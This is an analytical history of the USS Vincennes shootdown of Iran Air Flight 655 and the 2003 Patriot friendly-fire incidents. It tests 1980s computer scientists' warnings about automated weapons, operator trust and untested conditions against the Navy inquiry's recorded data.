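# The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as tests of 1980s warnings about military computers

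## The two weapon systems, the incidents and the people who gave the warnings

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Both weapons were among the most automated of their time. In the 1980s some computer professionals had publicly warned that such weapons would go wrong in battle and that their operators would be unable to correct them. Critics have since seen the shootdowns as confirmation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which parts of the work the machines did, what appeared on the screens, and how the crews interpreted it.

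### The shootdowns

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the Vincennes's crew mistook the climbing airliner for an F-14 fighter coming in to attack. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles struck the Airbus at 13,500 feet, about eight miles from the ship. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which came from a Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

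The first Patriot shootdown happened over Kuwait on 22 March 2003. A Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. A Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet, and the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. The battery's radar display had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, coming straight at the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence. Many accounts give the date as 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that it was 2348 on 22 March by Greenwich time and 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The ministry and US Central Command both used the earlier date.

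On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet on a bombing run near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported. (The date is probably in Greenwich time, since *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-submitted Aviation Safety Network entry, puts the loss at 00:45 local time the next day.) *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation blamed operators in two batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the shot to an earlier cause, a false ballistic missile track that radar interference had produced. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years. In his account, the Patriot missile flew toward the false track, found no target there, and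 homed on the Hornet.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon on technical matters, counted a third case of fratricide, the military term for killing or attacking one's own side by mistake. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the radar without injuring anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* gives the date as 24 March, while Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, gives it as 25 March.

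### What the machines do and what they leave to people

Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes, combines radar, computers and missiles for air defence. The U.S. Navy, in *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), calls it a total weapon system "from detection to kill". One radar simultaneously searches the sky, tracks what it finds and guides the missiles, and it can track more than 100 targets. Each contact receives a track number, under which the computers store its position, course, speed and altitude. Flight 655 was track 4131 for most of its brief time on the screens. For about the first minute, it also carried the number 4474, which later belonged to a different aircraft more than 100 miles away.

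Aegis detected and tracked the airliner automatically but did not identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Navy inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that humans still had to make that judgment.

A crew can choose to hand more of the work to the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe sets of rules, which the Navy calls doctrines, that operators switch on or off. Some send out identification queries or label a track friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed and course. Another identifies threatening targets and prompts the crew to engage them manually. The most automated, Auto-Special, fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless somebody intervenes. The 1988 software may have differed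 in places, but the Vincennes crew fired manually. Rogers turned a key, and the missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing the button that authorised the launch.

All this took place in the combat information center, the room in a warship where the crew watch the sensor displays and direct engagements. Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed contacts as symbols over a map. These screens could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to read it from the character read-out, a small text display on each console. Rogers habitually left the read-outs to operators he thought were better trained to use them, and they passed him the information by voice over crowded internal circuits. In the last minute before the launch, the displayed information and the spoken reports conflicted about whether the airliner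 was climbing or descending.

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each fire unit is a battery with a radar, a control station and several launchers. The coalition had about 60 fire units in the field in 2003. Two operators sit in the control station. According to Bertuccelli, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries if communications are working.

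The U.S. Army's field manual calls Patriot the first fully automated American air defence artillery weapon. It says that identification can be automatic or manual and, separately, that engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. He regards this as a difference in kind. An operator in automatic mode has very few chances to influence the engagement short of halting it, and has to notice in time that something needs halting.

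Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from, and learned that the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where a high tolerance for error made sense. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles left people too little time to take part in each engagement, and the Army came out of the war with a good deal of faith in the automatic mode.

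Accounts conflict over which mode the Patriot crews were using in 2003, which affects what the shootdowns can show. Bertuccelli, in slides from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a belief that both happened in automatic mode. Hawley supports this for the Hornet, reporting that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles with their launchers on standby, so an order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire. For the Tornado, however, the Ministry of Defence describes a Patriot crew that launched the missile itself and had about a minute to decide. This fits the statement by Kahn and colleagues that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

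Aegis and Patriot are more alike in design than in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both among fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. But Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy staffed and trained for human decisions, with several sailors working to identify a single track, while the Army taught Patriot crews to react fast and trust the system.

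### Identification friend or foe

Both crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct reply can identify a friend, but despite the name, IFF cannot identify a foe. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or its transponder may be broken or accidentally left off.

The reliability of a reply depends on its mode. Mode II is military. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, which Fogarty considered the least reliable basis for an engagement, since any aircraft can send it. Iranian military aircraft had done so, at times while flying along commercial air routes. Mode IV is military and encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. In Iraq, coalition aircraft also used Mode I, a simpler, unencrypted code.

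Over Kuwait, the Tornado sent no identification reply, and Patriot's computer used that silence as one of its criteria for classing the plane as a hostile missile. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, counted a reply against the aircraft it was tracking, because an operator reported Mode II with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

The operator read the Mode II reply on the remote control indicator, a device separate from the Aegis track file. The Aegis computers attach IFF replies to track numbers, and under track number 4131 the ship's tapes hold only a Mode III reply, the one Flight 655 was really sending. The remote control indicator accepts replies from a range of distances that the operator sets, and this range does not follow a moving aircraft. Fogarty's team concluded that the range had probably stayed near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on,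 so the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot shootdowns have become a stock military example of errors of commission, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a scholarly paper on the concept, cites them as such. The label fits only if there was other evidence to check, and it is not obvious that a battery with poor communications, facing a silent aircraft, had any.

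The Vincennes case fits the definition much less well. The track file showed the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it, but Rogers was hearing reports that it was descending. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat the case as a bias against the machine, but they overstate it when they write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis had recorded a climb and a Mode III reply, both consistent with an airliner, but people had labeled the track first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then F-14.

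"Bias against the machine" may be the wrong description. Psychologists call distrust of computer advice algorithm aversion, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, summarise research in which people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Nothing in the Navy inquiry suggests that the officers distrusted Aegis. The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat had the right altitude on his console but did not look at it. He testified that data meant nothing to him at that moment because "I reacted to people", colleagues he knew to be reliable. He neglected the display, which is a different failing from distrusting it or from believing a display that is wrong.

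The Mode II reading that started the F-14 story did appear on a machine, and an operator took it at face value. The chain of errors therefore began with some misplaced trust in equipment, even if the later errors were of the opposite kind. Whether the Vincennes can count as a case of people deferring to a computer depends largely on how much weight that first reading deserves.

### Who gave the warnings

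Most of the warnings came out of an argument about a different weapon, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the shield threatened to upset the balance of the Cold War. It would have depended on software to find, sort and engage large numbers of warheads within minutes, and nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack to test that software. In 1985 David Parnas, a well-known software engineer, resigned from a panel that advised the programme on computing and published his reasons. Other panel members thought a more loosely coordinated design could be made to work.

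Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) sided with the critics. Computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, started the group in the early 1980s because they were concerned about the part computers might play in a nuclear war. Its members built and studied computer systems for a living, which gave them authority on software, but few had experience with warships or missile batteries.

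The RISKS digest was less formal. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, began moderating it in 1985 as an online forum on the dangers of computer systems. Programmers, academics and engineers sent in news items, anecdotes and opinions, and Neumann chose what to publish. A contribution to RISKS is closer to a letter to the editor than to a study. Contributions written before July 1988 can count as predictions, while those written about the Vincennes afterwards, often within days and from early press reports, are interpretations.

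Together, these critics made three predictions that can be tested against the shootdowns. The automation prediction was that complex automated weapons would make or invite grave errors in battle. The operator-trust prediction was that people under time pressure would accept whatever the system displayed, leaving them with only nominal control. The untested-conditions prediction was that failures would come in circumstances that designers had not foreseen and trials had not covered. The critics were thinking mainly of a shield over a continent, which is a much larger system than a cruiser or a single battery, though Patriot's automatic mode did descend from an earlier attempt at missile defence.

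## What computer professionals predicted before 1988

The critics of the 1980s did not distinguish among the three predictions. They were trying to stop a missile shield or slow the nuclear arms race, and their most carefully argued papers mention neither Aegis nor Patriot. How much the shootdowns can confirm depends on what the critics had predicted.

### Why software needs a history of real use

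In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) published the eight short essays he had submitted with his resignation on 28 June. He had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and did not oppose military work. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber.

His argument begins with how engineers come to trust what they build. In an amplifier, a small change in input causes only a small change in output, so engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises. A simple digital device jumps between states, but it has so few that engineers can test them all. Computer hardware has a great many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and no such repetition, so one altered input can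 send a program down a path that nobody has examined.

Plenty of software still works, which Parnas attributes to trial and error. Companies release a program once the rate at which they find new errors falls to a level managers can accept, and they keep fixing it afterward. Military software was also fixed in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

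A missile shield would have no such history. Its programmers would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy could change that behavior during an attack. The attack might also knock out any of the computers or the links between them. Nobody could test the system realistically beforehand, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix the program or, for the most part, intervene. Parnas concluded that the builders could never be confident that they had succeeded. His claim is about what people could know, so the failure of another weapon doesn't, strictly speaking, confirm it.

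On the day he resigned, a congress of physicians against nuclear war opened in Budapest. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and belonged to CPSR, gave the congress a more philosophical version of the warning in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). His main example was a false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The officers who discussed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

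Smith thought that a mathematical proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the alarm. A programmer first forms a model of some part of the world, leaving most of it out, and then writes both a specification and a program in terms of that model. A "proof of correctness" shows only that the program agrees with the specification. If the specification asks for two numbers whose product is 14, a program that answers 1 and 14 satisfies it, even if the programmer wanted 2 and 7. The moon set off the alarm because of a mismatch between the model and the world, which such a proof doesn't examine. Simulations also rely on models, so only use in the real setting tests how well a model fits the world.

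In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, observed that designers test for the circumstances they have thought of, while the worst problems come from the ones they haven't. Routine operation would soon expose an error such as mistaking the rising moon for a missile attack, but not one that appears only on high alert, and nobody could sensibly create a series of international crises to look for such errors.

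Severo Ornstein, Lucy Suchman and Smith had already applied this reasoning to conventional warfare in *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*, written for CPSR in 1984 and reprinted in the magazine Cybernetic (1985). The paper criticised a five-year, $600 million programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. DARPA wanted a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy's carrier groups. It hoped that artificial intelligence would cope with fast and unpredictable fighting. The paper argued that such software, like any other, could act inappropriately in situations its designers had not anticipated, and opposed using it for decisions with devastating consequences. Borning similarly argued that a program built from experts' rules gives useful answers only where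 the experts foresaw the situation and supplied a rule.

All of this belongs to the untested-conditions prediction, which is the best argued of the three.

### How the machines would go wrong

The automation prediction rests on less evidence. Its most specific version is Parnas's remark about fire-control software, which directs weapons at targets. Programmers have to make assumptions about enemy weapons to write such software, and those assumptions determine how the program recognises a target, how often it samples the data and what it filters out as noise. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" where the assumptions were wrong. He had warheads and decoys in mind, but any air defence computer that classifies what it tracks needs similar assumptions.

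Borning added a case in which the hardware failed. NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, tested its links to other command posts by constantly sending filler messages. These had the same form as attack warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero. On 3 June 1980 a chip failed, and the system began filling in random digits. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines and then from the Soviet Union, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The officers in charge cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. The designers had left out the standard checks that would have caught a corrupted message.

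Safety measures can introduce faults. The first space shuttle carried four identical computers, plus a fifth with different software, so that it could survive the failure of one. A software patch left a 1 in 67 chance that these computers would start up out of step with each other, and this fault delayed the launch at the last minute.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had generalised this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, small faults can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. In tightly coupled systems, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop trouble from spreading. He argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however good their parts and people are, and that extra safety devices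 may make matters worse. He also thought that inquiries blamed operators too readily. Borning thought the idea applied to nuclear command systems. It is hard to say what would refute it, though, because Perrow gave no accident rate, and people can usually find complexity and tight coupling in a system once it has failed.

The automation prediction also covers weapons whose displays invite errors by what they show or omit. Parnas, Smith and Borning wrote about specifications, bugs and broken parts but, surprisingly, hardly at all about displays. Borning came closest when he remarked that a computer will typically give no sign when it has passed the limits of its abilities. These three papers therefore did not anticipate the argument that the displays on the Vincennes were at fault.

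### What they expected of operators

People caught the mistakes in the false alarms that the critics cited. In June 1980, officers noticed that NORAD itself had no sign of an attack, that the warnings followed no logical pattern and that different command posts were seeing different things. Borning thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. But he worried that much had depended on the officers having a few minutes to think, other sensors to consult and no crisis in the background. He expected officers to be less ready to blame a warning on computer error at a time of great tension. He also noted that the armed forces wanted computers to merge data from many sensors into a single picture, because people could no longer do it by hand. With more data and tighter deadlines, people would have less time to check the result.

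This is the clearest statement of the operator-trust prediction. It can be tested, because it would be false if crews under threat were as sceptical of their machines as crews in peacetime.

One of Borning's own stories shows a different danger, one that does not depend on computers. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, an American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. One general reportedly feared that all this might set off NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Borning told the story as a warning about large electronic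 warning systems, but the mistake was that people fitted unrelated events into a pattern they already feared.

Smith was less inclined to see the operator as a safeguard. He argued that designers who leave people out can be more confident of how the system will behave, but nobody can then override its mistakes. People who are allowed to intervene may do the wrong thing, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. He thought we should be uneasy about giving either a machine or a person only a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe. One remedy he suggested was to negotiate treaties that would slow the weapons down. On this view, having too little time to decide is dangerous whether or not the operator trusts the machine.

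In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a human supervisor in an automated industrial plant or aircraft cockpit might be of little use. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and the skills they would need in an emergency fade without practice. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more data, the person can't check the decision in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Researchers can test each of these claims on many operators in a laboratory. Bainbridge's argument differs slightly from the operator-trust prediction, because an operator may distrust the machine and still be unable to correct it.

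### Which weapons they had in mind

Parnas explicitly limited his argument to features peculiar to the missile shield, which he contrasted with aircraft software. A minor change to aircraft software required extensive ground tests and then flights that could come close to battle conditions, although bugs still turned up in combat. By that standard, Aegis and Patriot should have been more trustworthy than the shield if their trials resembled the combat in which they were later used. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also discussed only missile defence, for which he thought reliable software might be impossible. Smith's Budapest paper and Borning's article were about nuclear war. Borning mentioned Korean Air Lines Flight 007, an airliner the Soviet Union shot down in 1983, but only as a sign that the Soviet command system had problems.

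*Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), a collection edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman, extended the critics' general doubts to conventional weapons. Besides chapters on nuclear command and the missile shield, it had one by Chapman on the new high-technology weapons, one by Jonathan Jacky on DARPA's programme, and one by Parnas called "Computers in Weapons: The Limits of Confidence". Jacky recommended the book to readers of a military newsgroup in *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare* (1989). He called it quite partisan but extremely thoroughly researched, and cautioned that it did not describe existing weapons in technical depth. It was therefore a poor source for forecasts about a particular radar or console.

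People outside computing had a more concrete fear about air defence. *Beyond Visual Range*, which the Los Angeles Times published within days of the Vincennes shootdown, reported that Pentagon experts had known for years that weapons for destroying unseen aircraft had no sure way of identifying them. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who favoured these weapons, said flatly that American forces would shoot down their own planes in a major European war. These remarks came too late to count as predictions about the Vincennes, but almost 15 years before the Patriot fratricides of 2003. Although Moorer was talking about a different war, he came closer to describing those fratricides than any of the computer scientists had.

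The reasons also differed. Parnas and Smith feared software too complicated for anyone to understand, while the complaint about IFF was that old equipment did too little, and the natural remedy for that was more and better technology. The IFF equipment of the day dated from the mid-1950s and still used some vacuum tubes, and an Air Force official told the Los Angeles Times that it didn't always work when needed.

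### The defenders' answer

The office in charge of the missile shield had its own panel of experts from industry, government and universities, which Parnas had left. The panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), concluded that technology which could be developed within several years would be good enough for the computers and the battle management software. It agreed with the critics that software was the programme's most important problem, and proposed a looser design in which each battle station could fight largely on its own. Programmers could then write and test smaller programs, and the failure of one station need not bring down the rest. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued that the critics were assuming a single program when many small, separate ones would do.

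John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it doesn't answer Smith's point that a verified program can still rest on a bad model.

The defenders could also point to large systems that worked, such as telephone networks, air traffic control and existing air defences. These had grown over many years, with each version building on a predecessor in daily use, and nobody had proved any of them correct. The critics did not dispute this. Smith was impressed by how well telephone companies could model their connections, and both he and Parnas held that software becomes reliable through use. The two sides disagreed about whether a missile shield could mature in this way without a war.

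Parnas complained that nobody on the panel had built battle management software and that all its members stood to profit if the programme went on. This may have been a reason to be wary of their report, but it is not an argument against a looser design. Borning argued against the design itself. He said that a station fighting alone must still do everything the whole system does, so it is no easier to test. Stations would also still affect each other, for instance when one destroyed a warhead and the explosion filled another's sensors with noise. He cited the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its designers meant it to survive any single hardware fault, but in October 1980, after years of operation, one such fault brought down the whole network.

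Borning's argument is more convincing for the missile shield, because the first realistic test would have been the war itself. The defenders are more convincing about Aegis and Patriot, since crews can practise against target drones and programmers can correct the software between engagements. A failure in 1988 or 2003 therefore supports the critics only if realistic testing turned out to be impossible, or was done and did not help. If the Navy or the Army could have tested its system realistically and didn't, the service is at fault.

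### What a fair test requires

The texts of 1983 to 1987 all appeared before the Vincennes fired, so they did not benefit from hindsight, but many of their claims are too vague to test. Smith ended his paper with the thought that there will always be another moonrise, which no event could contradict. Borning wrote that he would not try to prove that failures would occur, only that there was considerable doubt whether military systems could be reliable enough. A fair test needs a claim made beforehand, an outcome that would have counted against it, and a rival explanation that implies a different outcome.

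The machine's records are the key evidence for testing the prediction about automation. If the sensors and computers had the right data and the crew still went wrong, the machine did not make the error, though a critic can reply that it made the error more likely. Rochlin (1990) argues roughly this in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treating the ship, its crew and its electronics as one system that failed. But if every human mistake near a computer counts as a system failure, no evidence could refute the prediction. The critic has to identify the feature that misled somebody and give a reason to think that simpler equipment would have worked better. The obvious alternative explanation is ordinary human error under stress, which would produce the same kind of mistake in crews with much less automation.

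The prediction that operators would trust computers too much is supported only if the machine was wrong, contrary evidence was available to the crew, and the crew followed the machine anyway. A crew that overlooked a correct display is evidence against the prediction. If the crew had no other information, its control may well have been nominal, as Bainbridge would expect, but we learn little about how much it trusted the machine. The main rival explanation is that training and orders were to blame. If so, a crew with the same equipment and better instructions should have held its fire.

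Every battle differs from every trial in some respect, so a failure supports the warning about untested conditions only if such a difference caused it. Smith's reasoning allows a stricter test than his closing line suggests. The program must have done what its specification required, in a situation that its writers had overlooked. A broken part or a coding mistake would not meet this test. Neither would a fault that trials had already revealed, because responsibility would then lie with whoever failed to act on the results.

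The choice of cases also biases the test. Critics picked these shootdowns because they went wrong, while Aegis ships and Patriot batteries have tracked many aircraft without firing at them. None of the critics had said how often such weapons would fail, so a few disasters can show that the failures they described were possible, but not that they were as likely as the warnings implied.

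## What the recordings and the Navy inquiry show about Flight 655

The Vincennes's computers recorded what they received and calculated, and these recordings can be used to check whether the computers had the right data when the crew made mistakes. Magnetic tapes held data from the radar, the weapons control computers, and the command and decision computers that kept the track files. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July 1988. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, copied everything except less than 1% of one minor tape, and the head of the centre's Aegis office testified that the data were as good as any they had worked with.

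Rear Admiral Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crews' testimony. In the timeline that the U.S. Department of Defense published, the underlined events come from the tapes. The rest come from witnesses and logs, and the team had to estimate some of their times. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral Crowe released a 53-page unclassified version of the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A less heavily censored copy gives the times of the last events to the second.

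The head of the Aegis office led the technical analysis, which is a reason to be careful with the report's praise for the equipment. The report's account of the flight is easier to trust because other sources support it. Witnesses aboard the frigate Sides also remembered a climbing aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization's own fact-finding investigation, which its Council considered in December 1988, also found a flight profile consistent with a commercial aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

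The findings also embarrassed the Navy. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

### Seven minutes and eight seconds

The airliner took off at 06:47 Greenwich time. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet above the runway. The airliner's transponder was sending 6760, the Mode III code the control tower had assigned. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as the task force's standing instructions required for all tracks coming from Iran. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

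The identification supervisor, a petty officer, checked the airline schedule at his console. Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 and was 27 minutes late, and the crew did not find it in the schedule. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the delay, the darkness of the room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

At 06:49, with the airliner 40 miles away, the Vincennes sent its first radio warning on the military distress frequency. It began using the civilian distress frequency a minute later. The Vincennes sent eight warnings and the Sides sent one, but neither ship got an answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. According to the Los Angeles Times, ICAO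 found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, and another crew member tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the Iranian boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the combat information center.

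By 06:51 the aircraft was 28 miles away. The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about this time another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

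Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected none of the radar emissions he expected from an attacking fighter. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later and struck at 06:54:43, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected the airliner.

The tapes recorded every button that the console operators pressed in the meantime. The missile system supervisor requested a guidance radar more than 20 times, and the software rejected each request because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished authorising the engagement. The coordinator, who had not completed the formal qualification for his post, pressed the wrong button five times in response to the prompt "SELECT WEAPON". He did not press the right one until three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Because the software blocked the engagement until people had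 given each authorisation, the crew did control the firing, even though their information was bad.

The table compares the recorded values with what crew members reported at the time or remembered afterwards. The entries in the last column come from several people and do not always agree.

| Greenwich time | Range | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or remembered by crew members |
|---|---|---|---|
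| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet; Mode III 6760 | Mode III 6675 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet, 334 knots; Mode III 6760 | 9,000 feet; Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| 06:52 | 25 miles | 8,400 feet and climbing, about 360 knots | 12,000 feet, then starting to descend |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet and climbing, about 375 knots | 7,700 feet (one witness); 7,800 feet, 450 knots (another) |
| 06:54 | 12 miles | About 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
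| 06:54:22, launch | 10 miles | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 10,000 feet and descending |
| 06:54:43, impact | 8 miles | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,000 feet, at a range of 6 miles |

The crew could not have identified the aircraft even from its correct speed. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The false figure still spread beyond the ship. The identification supervisor remembered 445 knots, or about 512 miles an hour, which fits Crowe's first public statement.

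Rogers believed that the aircraft was coming straight at his ship, and Crowe agreed. The recorded figures suggest that, on its steady course of about 210 degrees, it would have passed nearly four miles to one side of the ship's position, which is still close enough to worry a captain. An aircraft on a collision course stays on the same bearing, but this one's bearing from the ship moved from 25 degrees at 34 miles to 18 degrees at 16 miles and 1 degree when it was hit.

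Some of the crew were reading the correct altitude. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and each figure matched the computers' data. The warnings were recorded on tape, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. As late as 06:52, someone in the combat information center was describing a climbing aircraft over the radio.

The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The tapes show the airliner passing through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell to the sea, and Fogarty concluded that this was what the supervisor had seen. The ship's report that evening described the aircraft it had engaged as at 7,800 feet and descending. Part of the evidence for an attack was therefore an altitude reading taken as the airliner fell, although this cannot explain the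 reports of a descent before the launch.

### Where the fighter's reply came from

Fogarty's analysts used the tapes to work out how the identification supervisor could have mistaken another aircraft's Mode II reply for the airliner's. The supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as the plane left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the symbol moved about seven miles towards the ship, but the range on the remote control indicator, which had to be set by hand, stayed on the airfield. Any aircraft at the airfield that answered the ship's query would have shown up on the indicator while the supervisor had the airliner selected.

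The curve of the earth would normally hide an aircraft on the ground at that distance. But on 3 July there was a strong duct over the water, a layer of air that carries radio waves along the surface and beyond the usual horizon. According to weather data, the duct's top was at about 485 feet, and the tapes showed that the ship's radar was detecting objects at unusual distances. Fogarty thought that an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport on the ground could have sent the reply. The airliner was an unlikely source because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

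This is a plausible reconstruction, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. The tapes contain no Mode II reply for the airliner's track. The evidence that one appeared on the indicator is testimony from the supervisor and a few colleagues. Some of them also remembered a wrong Mode III code, 6675. Fogarty blamed poor memory for this, although the same distant aircraft could have sent both codes.

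Fogarty also suggested that operators confused Mode II code 1100 with Mode I code 11, which an Iranian C-130 was sending as it took off. The radar first detected the C-130 at about the time of the missile launch, four minutes after the F-14 report, so it can hardly have caused the original mistake. A routine check on 12 July also found that one of the 16 phase shifters that steer the IFF antenna's beam had no power. The inquiry called the effect insignificant, but accepted that the fault might occasionally let the antenna pick up a reply from a direction it was not pointing in.

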